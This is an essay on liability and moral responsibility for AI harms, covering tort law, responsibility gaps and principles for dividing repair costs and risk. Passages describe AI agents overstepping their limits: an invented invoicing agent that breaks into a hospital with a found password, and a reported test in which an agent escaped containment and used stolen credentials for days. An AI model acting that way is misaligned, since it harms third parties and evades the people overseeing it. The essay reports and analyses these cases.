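# Who Should Answer and Pay for AI Harms Before Adequate Rules Are in Place

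## What has to be divided, and among whom

Law, economics and moral philosophy all study liability for harm from artificial intelligence. They ask who must answer when an AI system injures someone, who must pay to make such injuries rarer, and who bears the risk that precautions can't remove. In older hazardous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, statutes, inspectors and insurers settle many of these questions before an accident. Companies are building advanced AI while most of those arrangements are unfinished or missing, so people can get hurt before anyone has decided who owes them what.

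### The transition

The transition is the period between building advanced AI under few binding rules and building it under enforced standards, independent checks and reliable compensation. Some rules already exist, but they are patchy. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the European Union has begun to enforce its AI Act, and regulators can fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content. The Act's more substantial rules, for high-risk systems, have not yet taken effect. In the United States, the main AI-specific federal statute so far covers intimate images published without the subject's consent.

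Outsiders also have trouble seeing what goes wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Such filings exist to warn investors, so an omission doesn't prove concealment, but they are among the few public records of AI risk.

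Victims also need to find someone who is answerable and can pay. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that few AI cases have reached judgment and that a company's resources limit what a court can make it pay. After a large enough accident, victims will not be fully compensated, whatever the law provides.

At the end of the transition, AI oversight would look roughly like that of civil aviation, with standards that can be enforced, outside inspectors with enough access to detect violations, and compensation that injured people can get without winning a novel lawsuit. These changes can arrive at different times. From December 2026, an EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, so in Europe compensation may well improve before inspection does.

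### Three burdens

"Paying for AI harm" can refer to several burdens, which can fall on different people. Repair mostly means paying compensation for harm that has already happened, but it can also mean rebuilding a damaged system or correcting a record. Prevention includes paying for testing and security staff. Restraint means delaying a model or withholding a feature, so the company loses revenue and its customers go without something useful. The remaining risk is the chance of harm left after the precautions actually taken, and somebody bears it even if the harm never happens.

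Remaining risk is easy to overlook because bearing it involves no visible payment. Suppose a thousand hospitals each face a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing €10 million to a misbehaving AI system. On average, one hospital a year suffers the loss and may be able to sue. The other 999 have each carried an expected loss of €10,000 and have nothing to sue over. A risk that they neither chose nor are compensated for bearing is a risk externality.

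By default, English law leaves the loss with whoever suffers it when nobody is at fault and product liability, which has a narrow reach, does not apply. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that explains how existing English law applies to new technology, set out this position in a legal statement on AI harms published in July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that in such cases "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

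An arrangement can handle one burden well but fail to address the others. For example, a public fund that compensates every injured hospital gives developers no new reason to test their models, and a strict duty to test does not compensate a hospital when a well-tested system fails.

### The parties

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain that runs from developer to deployer to user to "recipient". The UKJT works with a longer list which, as Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports, also includes data providers and hosting suppliers. Both are maps of a commercial chain, and they leave out the people who finance it and the governments at either end. With those added, the parties are:

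- Developers, who train the models. A frontier developer trains the most capable ones. Developers know most about a model's weaknesses and often little about where it will end up.
- Investors, who supply the capital and share the profit. Company law normally limits their loss to what they put in.
- Cloud hosts, who run models on their machines and can switch them off.
- Deployers, who put a model to use in a product or service, often a model they did not train. Several may work in sequence, and many are smaller and less technically able than the developer.
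- Users, whether firms or private people, who give the system its task.
- Home states, where the developer or host has its seat. They can regulate it and they collect its taxes.
- Affected states, where the harm lands.
- People exposed without a say, including Reed and colleagues' recipients, who experience what the AI does and had no part in producing it.

The labels vary between sources. The EU's AI Act calls a system's developer the "provider", and it uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.

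### One harm, followed along the chain

Take an invented case. A developer trains a general-purpose model and a cloud company hosts it. A software firm, the deployer, builds the model into an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and sells the agent as a way to chase unpaid invoices. A medical wholesaler tells its copy to get a hospital abroad to settle an overdue account. The hospital's payment portal rejects the request. The agent then finds an old password in a shared file, logs in and alters the ordering records. The pharmacy system locks up for two days, the hospital cancels operations, and the loss comes to €10 million. (The break-in is not far-fetched: Reed and colleagues cite a newspaper report of July 2026 about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform.)

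The wholesaler will answer that it asked only for a payment, not a break-in. Reed and colleagues would describe the agent as having "solution autonomy", meaning that the user sets the goal and the system picks the means. How far that excuses a user may depend on what the user could understand. A Lawfare article proposes that users' accountability should grow with their ability to make informed choices about deployment.

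The deployer will blame both the wholesaler that directed the agent at the hospital and the developer whose model misbehaved. Its contracts may not help it much. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers typically sell such software "as is", cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid, and offer indemnities that seldom cover harm an agent does to third parties. A deployer that had to pay the hospital might recover no more than its subscription fees.

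The developer will reply that it built a general-purpose tool and could not know that anyone would use it on a hospital's accounts. This reply has some merit. As *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains, the developer of a task-specific model knows the final use and often works with the customer, whereas many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. The reply is stronger if the deployer tampered with the model. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when a downstream firm removes safety guardrails, the developer should bear less liability and the deployer or user more.

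The host will say that it only rented out machines. Whoever wrote the connector that let the agent log in to outside portals may be overlooked, because such tool makers often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies this gap. All of them will ask why the hospital left a working password in a shared file. The developer's home state may find that no one broke its rules, and the hospital's state may have no power over companies with no assets there.

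Most of these replies could be sincere. Knowledge of the risks is split among firms, partly because of commercial confidentiality, and some risks arise only when the parts interact. Reed and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody in the chain has a complete picture. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

Harm from AI can raise two problems of responsibility, which need different remedies. Business ethicists speak of a "many hands" problem when a bad outcome has many contributors and no clear culprit. In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined "responsibility gap" for a worse problem, in which a machine acts in ways its maker could neither foresee nor control, so no one is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out both ideas for AI agents. If the hospital has a many hands problem, good records and a rule for dividing the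 cost would solve much of the problem. If it has a true responsibility gap, either someone who was not at fault pays or the hospital absorbs the loss. The invented case seems to be mostly a many hands problem, since people decided how much access the agent should have and how much to test it.

Lawyers disagree about how well existing law deals with AI harms. The UKJT holds that English law can generally deal with them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found that the law in England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*. The UKJT may be addressing whether legal principles exist, and the Institute whether an injured person would get anything out of them.

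### Looking back and looking forward

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for past harm, through blame, apology, repair or payment. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to prevent or reduce future harm, whether or not one is to blame for the danger. Usage varies slightly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) also counts remedying harm as forward-looking, because one can ask who should remedy a harm without asking who caused it.

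Backward-looking responsibility is harder to establish. *Gone with the Wind*, an article about contamination from genetically modified crops, lists the usual conditions: freedom of action, foreseeability, wrongdoing, causality and capacity. Foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality all depend on knowledge, so honest ignorance weakens the case for blame. Forward-looking responsibility can require less. According to *Institutional Responsibility is Prior to Personal Responsibility in a Pandemic*, it may come from a person's role, from having caused the problem, or simply from being able to help.

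Blame for a harm and the duty to prevent the next one can fall on different parties. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems and leaves it without a pharmacy for two days. If the deployer gave the agent far too much access, most of the blame belongs to the deployer, which may be a firm of twelve people with no ability to retrain a model. The developer can retrain it, and the host can cut the agent off within minutes. The duty to prevent another break-in may therefore fall on the developer and the host, even if they did nothing wrong in this one.

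Failing in a forward-looking duty to prevent harm can lead to backward-looking responsibility, because the failure can itself be the wrongdoing that blame requires. *The Food Warden* draws this link from the philosophy of technology. If the developer learns of the first break-in and does nothing, and the same agent then gets into a second hospital, the developer can no longer say that it could not have known.

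### How courts turn responsibility into money

An injured person who has no contract with the defendant usually sues in tort, the part of law that compensates people for wrongful injury. Under negligence, the ordinary standard, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care is hard to define while the industry's safety practices are still forming. An essay in Noema argues that, in practice, an AI developer is liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the injury.

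Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts apply this standard to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and in a more mixed form to defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous but note that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that under current law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The choice between negligence and strict liability determines who bears the remaining risk. If every company in the invented case took reasonable care, the hospital would bear the €10 million loss under negligence, while under strict liability whichever company the rule covers would bear it.

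Under either standard the hospital must prove causation. The basic test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. This can give odd results when several parties contributed. If the agent would have found another way in, for example, the password in the shared file doesn't count as a cause. Whittaker notes that English courts may then ask whether a party materially contributed to the damage. They also consider intervening acts. A criminal's decision to stab someone normally relieves the knife maker of liability, and the UKJT reasons similarly about people who misuse AI. But when an AI acts autonomously, Freshfields reports, the UKJT considers it "highly likely that a developer and/or deployer" would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This is encouraging for the hospital, but the "and/or" leaves open how the two companies would divide the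 cost.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, which matters when another cannot pay. Suppose a court puts 70% of the fault on the deployer, 20% on the developer and 10% on the wholesaler, and the deployer goes bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the hospital collects €3 million of its €10 million. Under joint and several liability, it can collect all €10 million from the developer. The developer may then recover €1 million from the wholesaler, but it still bears €9 million, although its own share was €2 million. The rule protects the victim by making solvent defendants bear the risk of insolvent ones, whether or not that is fair to a developer with a fifth of the fault.

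### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Even a court that knew every fact about the hospital's case would face disagreements about fairness and about effects. Whether a careful developer owes the hospital anything is a moral question, and people can make progress on it by argument. But moral argument can't show whether the developer would have tested more if it had known it might have to pay. Economists use models to study that question, and their results depend on what they assume firms know and can afford. The histories of nuclear power, oil, toxic waste and vaccines show how payment worked once legislatures had decided who would pay, though those hazards differ from AI.

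Statutes and treaties establish who must pay, and court records show who did, but neither can show whether the result was fair. Court records are also sparse because parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment. Surveys show which division of the burden people would accept, though people can be wrong about both what is just and what deters a company. Insurers' prices are informative because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but a refusal to insure may mean either that the danger is too large or only that it is too new to price. When developers and governments take on duties, the text shows what they promised, but only their later conduct shows whether they kept those promises when doing so was expensive.

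## Moral arguments about who should repair past harm

Since the 1990s, philosophers have debated a climate problem much like the hospital's. Many parties emitted greenhouse gases, usually for profit and at first without knowing the harm they caused, and much of the damage falls on people who gained little. These moral arguments mostly concern countries, but the reasons apply to companies too. Countries' differing duties under environmental treaties are a separate legal matter.

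### Cause, gain and wealth

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue begins with a rule parents teach their children: clean up your own mess. He gives two reasons. People who know they will have to clean up avoid making messes that cost more than they are worth. And people who keep the benefits of an activity but leave its costs to others, without asking them, gain at their expense. From this he derives the contribution principle, which holds that those who imposed the costs must later carry extra burdens at least as large as the unfair advantage they took.

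Rich countries have objected that everyone gained from industry, for example through medicines. Shue answers that poor countries mostly had to pay for what they received. One could give the same answer to an AI developer that points to the public benefits of its models, and the hospital in the invented case was not even a customer.

Shue's article uses the benefit principle, under which those who gained from the harmful activity pay, only as a supporting reason why people alive today owe something for their ancestors' emissions. The political theorist Simon Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, treats it as a separate principle, because under it people who polluted nothing can still owe money. He also doubts that it works for old emissions. Without industrialisation different people would have been born, so nobody now alive can be better off than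 they would otherwise have been. This problem, which Caney takes from Derek Parfit, hardly applies to AI, since the investors and customers existed before the models did. The practical difficulty is measuring gain. A developer can lose money every year while others gain from its work, as its shareholders grow rich on paper, its cloud host sells it computing power and its customers save hours of work.

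Under the ability principle, those with the most resources contribute the most. Shue defends it with an example of three parties who earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. A levy of one third takes the same share from each but leaves the poorest with $600, less than it needs to survive. He adds a guaranteed minimum, under which nobody who lacks the essentials of a decent life should have to sacrifice anything for the common effort.

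Shue limits the ability-to-pay principle to parties who are already "bound to contribute to some common endeavour". The principle can divide a bill among AI companies, but it doesn't explain why they should pay rather than a rich supermarket chain. Caney applies the principle more broadly, using Peter Singer's example of a child face down in a puddle. A passer-by has to help even if they did not push the child in. That reasoning also applies to the supermarket chain, though it probably supports a general tax better than a demand on one uninvolved company.

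### One bill divided three ways

Suppose three firms must fund $10 billion of repairs, and everyone agrees on the facts.

| Principle | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (share of causation) | 50%: $5 billion | 30%: $3 billion | 20%: $2 billion |
| Benefit (share of profit) | 10%: $1 billion | 60%: $6 billion | 30%: $3 billion |
| Ability (share of wealth) | 20%: $2 billion | 30%: $3 billion | 50%: $5 billion |

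Firm A might be a young laboratory whose model did most of the damage, Firm B the company that sold it successfully, and Firm C a rich cloud host. A would pay five times as much under the contribution principle as under the benefit principle. A will therefore argue for benefit and C for contribution, while B will accept any principle except benefit. Averaging the three rows would give a compromise, but it is hard to find a reason for it.

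Caney instead applies the principles in order. First, those who have exceeded their fair quota of emissions since 1990 compensate for the excess. The most advantaged then pay for emissions that nobody else can fairly or practically be charged for: those of earlier generations, of people who were excusably ignorant, and of polluters who refuse to pay. The most advantaged must also build institutions that discourage future refusals. Suppose Firm A can pay only $1 billion of its $5 billion share. If B and C split the remaining $4 billion by wealth, in the ratio 30 to 50, B pays another $1.5 billion and C another $2.5 billion, bringing each firm's total to $4.5 billion. C pays more than twice its causal share solely because it can afford to.

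Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's scheme ignores the difference between emissions that are easy to avoid and those that are hard to avoid. He also thinks it asks too little of poor polluters for costs they created. In AI, a firm that skipped a cheap test and a firm that did everything it could may have contributed equally to a harm, but most people would want the first to pay more. And if poor firms owe little, companies have a reason to keep their riskiest work in poor firms. Caney partly answers this second objection by arguing that poor polluters who later become rich should pay then. A start-up that cannot compensate the hospital this year could owe the money out of next year's funding round.

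The causation row is probably the hardest to fill in. Caney distinguishes between pollution traceable from a single act to its victims and pollution, like global warming, traceable only to a group. In the second case, each member of the group pays in proportion to its emissions. The hospital's loss is traceable to one model and one deployer. A general rise in fraud after voice-cloning tools become cheap would not be traceable to anyone in particular, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide for measuring each contributor's share. Sales, computing power and number of users would each produce a different table.

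### "We could not have known"

Shue thinks a developer confuses punishment with responsibility if it pleads that it had no idea its model would cause harm. It would be unfair to punish early factory owners for harm they could not have foreseen, for instance by charging them double or triple damages. But it is fair to make them repair the damage, because people who break something and expect others to clean it up are treating those others as servants.

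Caney is not persuaded by Shue's argument. He asks why it would be fairer to impose a financial burden than a punishment on someone who didn't know an activity was harmful and had no way of finding out. He thinks Shue considers only the victims' side.

The disagreement matters most when there is no third party to pay. Caney can excuse the ignorant because, in his scheme, the most advantaged pay in their place. During the transition the hospital will usually have no such fund, so excusing the developer leaves the loss with the hospital, which knew even less and gained nothing. If only the developer or the hospital can pay, Shue seems to be right that the developer should.

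The leading developers also have a weak claim to ignorance. In the climate debate, some writers accept ignorance as an excuse for emissions only up to a certain date, which Eric Neumayer sets in the mid-1980s and Singer in 1990. AI has a similar public marker. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies continued to develop AI afterwards.

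But a warning about extinction doesn't show that anyone foresaw harm from an invoicing agent with an old password. The developer's test results and records of earlier incidents would be better evidence. The public warnings do support the argument, which Caney mentions in a footnote, that people with reason to suspect a danger should have been cautious even before they had proof. A company that says it cannot rule out catastrophe has such a reason.

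If lawyers and moralists use a developer's warnings against it, they risk punishing candour and encouraging other developers to keep quiet. It would be safer to judge a company by what anyone in its position could have learned from testing, regardless of what it said in public. By that standard, a frontier developer has little excuse, while a deployer with twelve employees and no access to the model's training may have a good one.

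### "Someone else would have built it"

The second common defence is that the harm would have happened anyway, because a rival would have released a similar model within months. This resembles the but-for test that courts use for causation. If the rival's model would also have broken into the hospital, the developer's decision seems to have made no difference.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. He imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, where either bullet alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but if that were an excuse, neither would have done wrong. Parfit identifies the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.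 If three developers each release a model that scammers use interchangeably, and withdrawing the models would have helped the victims only if all three developers had done it, then all three belong to the responsible group.

The defence usually concerns a different case, in which one developer acted and the others only would have. It is an even weaker reason not to pay in that case. Someone who steals an unlocked bicycle must return it, even if another thief would have taken it. The would-be thief owes the owner nothing, because he took nothing. Similarly, the developer whose model broke into the hospital caused the break-in and collected the revenue, while its rivals did neither.

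Whether another developer would have built the same system anyway has some bearing on blame. A developer that entered the field because it expected its rivals to be reckless, and then took more care than they did, deserves less criticism than one that entered only for the money. But every developer can claim this, and they can't all be more careful than the others. The expectation that rivals will be reckless is also partly self-fulfilling, since each new entrant gives the rest a reason to hurry. And the other developer might have built the system a year later, when the hospital had better defences or better legal rules were in place.

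### If nobody could predict or control it

Both defences offer an excuse for someone who would otherwise be responsible. If Matthias is right that there is a responsibility gap, some harms have no such person, so no excuse is needed. Makers of conventional machines usually have the knowledge and control that blame requires, because the machine follows their design. A learning system acquires its behaviour from data and experience, and follows rules that nobody wrote. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is justly to blame for some of the harms they cause.

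Blaming the machine would not help. РБК-Україна's *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* ("Who is to blame for AI's mistakes") reports on a paper in a Royal Society journal that breaks responsible autonomy into six components. According to the paper, no current AI system has responsible autonomy. The systems in two AI safety incidents of 2026 lacked at least three of the six components, since their goals and rules came from outside and people could change or cancel them. According to an article on AIhub, engineers and moral philosophers use "autonomous" in unrelated senses. A company that explains a failure by its system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from its own decisions about training and permissions.

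The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish noticed that the wrong person often gets the blame after accidents with automated systems. She called that person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs the impact to protect the driver, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its owners. Gujral (2026), in *Book Excerpt*, describes the usual victim as an operator who had little control and warns that companies may design systems to produce this result.

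In the invented case, the obvious person to hold responsible is a clerk at the wholesaler who approved the agent's plan along with 300 others that day. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains why such clerks will be common. Each additional AI action costs almost nothing, but real review takes a person's attention, so organisations use human sign-off to appear responsible. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) describes a similar shift when the public shames individuals for using AI, and compares it to criticising the climate activist Greta Thunberg for her plastic bottles.

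Elish's idea doesn't refute Matthias, because there may be nobody left who had real control once the clerk is excused. But it shows that people who claim there is a gap can benefit from it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a different approach in 2021 and divided the gap into four:

- A culpability gap, when nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- A moral accountability gap, when nobody involved can explain to the injured person why it happened.
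- A public accountability gap, when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens.
- An active responsibility gap, when the people who build and run the system do not see preventing harm as their job.

Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. If a rule made the developer pay the hospital automatically, the hospital would get its €10 million but still have no explanation, and the deployer's engineers might go on handing out passwords as before. Khomkhunsorn (2025) notes in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that ethicists have mostly concentrated on culpability, and argues that there is no culpability gap but there are real gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

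Some lawyers deny that autonomy creates a gap. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. Judges infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it without treating the agent as a person. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. The law can therefore make someone pay even when an AI acts autonomously, but a court's willingness to impute intent does not settle Matthias's question of whether anyone deserves blame.

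### Hilbert's five layers

The most direct attempt to close the gap is *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, which Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, published in the journal PNAS in October 2026. He starts from how machine learning works. In ordinary programming, people write the method and the computer follows it. In machine learning, people supply data and a goal, and the computer searches for a method. Someone always has to choose the goal before any learning can begin, and Hilbert follows the human choices from there through five layers. In the hospital's case they might look like this:

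1. The objective: the developer rewarded its model for completing tasks.
2. Training and alignment: the developer chose the data and feedback, which did too little to teach the model to stop when a portal refuses it.
3. Deployment: the software firm let the agent open shared files and log in to outside systems.
4. Use: the wholesaler told it to get the account settled.
5. Care after release: someone should have been watching the logs and reacting to earlier trouble.

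Unusually, Hilbert lists investors alongside developers at the first layer. He would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he asks at every layer whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility.

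Tracing the layers works well in one of Hilbert's examples and less well in another. In the first, American health systems used an algorithm to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its designers had chosen past medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, so it underserved Black patients, who were sicker than the white patients it favoured. The designers meant no harm, but their choice of goal explains all of it, and tracing the layers reveals that choice at once.

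In the other example, a company tested an AI agent's hacking ability with its safety classifiers switched off. To raise its test score, the agent escaped its containment, used stolen credentials to get into an unrelated company and carried on for four and a half days, over roughly 17,600 recovered actions. People chose the scoring, disabled the classifiers and built the containment that failed, but nobody chose the break-in. The layers show whom to question, but whether those people are to blame depends on whether they should have expected an agent to leave the test, the question Matthias raised.

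Matthias argued that the choices people make when they build learning systems do not always give them enough knowledge and control to deserve blame for what follows. Hilbert partly concedes this when he writes that unforeseeability can "attenuate the degree of responsibility and culpability". He sets no minimum, so in an extreme case both could fall to almost nothing at every layer.

His stronger reply concerns what a person has to foresee. He points out that people use machine learning because they cannot specify the output in advance; if they could, a lookup table would do. A company that sells such a system has knowingly chosen unpredictability. For the company to be responsible, it is enough that agents sometimes get around obstacles in ways their users never intended and that the company could have limited the damage, even if it did not foresee the particular password or hospital. Each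 published incident makes this easier to show, so a harm that might have fallen into the gap in 2020 may no longer do so in 2026.

The remaining gap is narrow. It covers only harm of a kind nobody had reason to expect, from a system its makers tested and supervised with reasonable care. Such cases are probably rare among the harms reported in the news, but they could become more common if AI capabilities grow faster than people's understanding of them.

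Two different practical problems can look like the same gap in responsibility. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Someone may well be to blame, but nobody can prove it, and better logs would help. Weinstock and his colleagues also compare some AI systems to wild foxes, which have no owner. When thousands of developers copy and modify an open model, the person who released it may no longer be able to correct it, and the victim may never learn whose copy did the damage.

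In the few cases that remain, everyone behaved well, so better logs would not reveal anyone at fault. The argument for compensating the hospital must then rest on something other than blame. On Shue's view, the developer would still have to repair the harm because its model caused it. Caney would not make the developer pay under the polluter-pays principle, but might make it pay the same amount because it is rich.

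## Moral arguments about imposing the risk that remains

A developer that pays for all the harm it causes may still have had no right to risk causing it. If a thousand hospitals are exposed to a misbehaving AI system and 999 of them suffer no loss in a typical year, there is nothing to compensate those 999 for. Whether anyone has wronged them depends on what makes it permissible to expose people to a risk they did not accept.

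### When exposure is acceptable

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless there is a good enough reason to override it. On his criterion, exposure is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. An absolute right not to be endangered would rule out driving, flying and cooking with gas in a block of flats. But if a risk were acceptable whenever its total benefits exceeded its total expected harm, a factory could slowly poison a few neighbours as long as enough customers gained.

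Driving probably passes Hansson's test. Drivers endanger each other, but they all gain from being able to drive, and people who never drive still benefit from deliveries and ambulances. The test applies to the whole system of risks, so nobody has to show that each car journey benefits each pedestrian.

Some people get enough from AI to justify exposing them to its risks, and others don't. A hospital that uses AI to read scans gets something in return for the risk that AI agents will break into its systems, while a hospital that can't afford such tools faces the same agents and gets much less. The system that permits these risks also has to be fair, and it might not be if everyone gained slightly while the firms that created the danger kept nearly all the profit.

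### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that permits it. Contractualists weigh each person's objection separately, so small gains to many people do not together outweigh one person's grave loss. They disagree about when to assess these objections. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, which considers the losses of the people who end up harmed. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view, which considers each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed.

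Suppose an AI system handles medical paperwork for a million people and saves each of them ten hours a year. Each person also has a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying from one of the system's mistakes, so on average one person dies each year. If that person would otherwise have lived another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, each user's expected loss is about 21 minutes of life a year.

The system is permissible on Frick's ex ante view, because every user saves ten hours of paperwork for an expected loss of 21 minutes of life, and nobody can reasonably reject that trade. It is wrong on the ex post view, because one person loses 40 years of life, and no survivor has nearly as strong an objection to doing ten hours of paperwork.

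*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between these views as a dilemma. If actual losses count, most public policy is hard to justify, since almost any large road scheme will eventually kill someone. If only prospects count, contractualism may become hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Cost-benefit analysis and the ex ante view lead to different conclusions when some of the people at risk gain nothing. Suppose only half of the million use the system, but its mistakes endanger everyone's records equally. The users gain five million hours in total and the expected loss is still 350,000 hours, so a cost-benefit analyst would approve. But each non-user loses 21 minutes in expectation and gets nothing, and so can object even on the ex ante view. Many of AI's risks to outsiders are like this. To answer the objection, the developer has to lower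 the risk or give the non-users something worth more than 21 minutes.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they suffer. On that view, if accepting the risk was a good bargain for every user even without a promise of payment, nobody had grounds to object beforehand, and bad luck later does not create any. This seems wrong, since the dead user's family surely has a claim. One could use people's prospects beforehand to decide whether the system may run, and their actual losses to decide who receives payment. Paying the family €10 million would cost each of the million users €10.

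### A share for everyone exposed

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human thinking ability, could destroy humanity, everyone alive at the time bears part of the risk. Fairness therefore requires that they all get part of the benefits if things go well. The paper's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears the risk.

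They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging payment for exposure to the risk itself. The principle matters most where full compensation after the harm is impossible, because the victim is dead or the responsible party can't pay. Each of the thousand hospitals would receive its expected loss of €10,000 a year. The total is €10 million, the same as compensating the one hospital that suffers the loss. But that hospital would be €9,990,000 short unless it had spent its payment on insurance, so paying for exposure is a poor substitute when the loss can be compensated afterwards.

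Bostrom and colleagues also warn against discouraging useful experiments. A firm that has to pay for all the risks it imposes on outsiders, but earns nothing from the benefits it gives them, may experiment too little.

Sharing could be cheap if AI made the world very rich. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of output would give everyone $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, they think, whether the winners give something matters more than how generous they are. They also see a reason to agree on sharing early, because while nobody knows who will build superintelligence, a promise to share works like insurance for all the contenders.

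*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract for this purpose. An AI firm would voluntarily agree to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The rates would rise in steps, as with income tax, as the firm's profit grew as a share of world output. The paper's example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

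| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Owed on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 (profit does not reach this slice) |

The firm owes $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that is $49 each. If a life is worth $5 million, $49 compensates someone for about a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Each person would need $50,000 for a one-in-100 risk.

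The comparison is a little unfair, because O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to deal with unemployment and inequality. But it shows how far a generous-sounding promise can fall short as payment for a serious risk. The amount owed under the clause also depends on profit rather than risk. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. A developer that loses money every year would also owe nothing, however much risk it imposed.

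Money from future profits also reaches only survivors. If an AI system killed the girl in Azerbaijan, her family might collect her share, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect. A developer could instead pay her in advance with money from investors, though few people would accept a large chance of death for any amount of money.

Promising people a share does not amount to getting their consent either. If a neighbour stakes your house in a card game and promises you half the winnings, you can object that you had no say, even if he is an excellent player and the promise improves your prospects. A developer cannot ask eight billion people for consent, and if it could, a single refusal would stop every project. The nearest substitute is a decision by institutions that represent the people at risk, but the girl's family has no vote in the countries where frontier developers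 are based. Consent could also become less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an AI system that can talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and suggest that a person's consent might then count only if they had a qualified AI adviser.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting to build superintelligence until the risk is smaller would impose less risk on people, but some of them would die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent medicine might have saved many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

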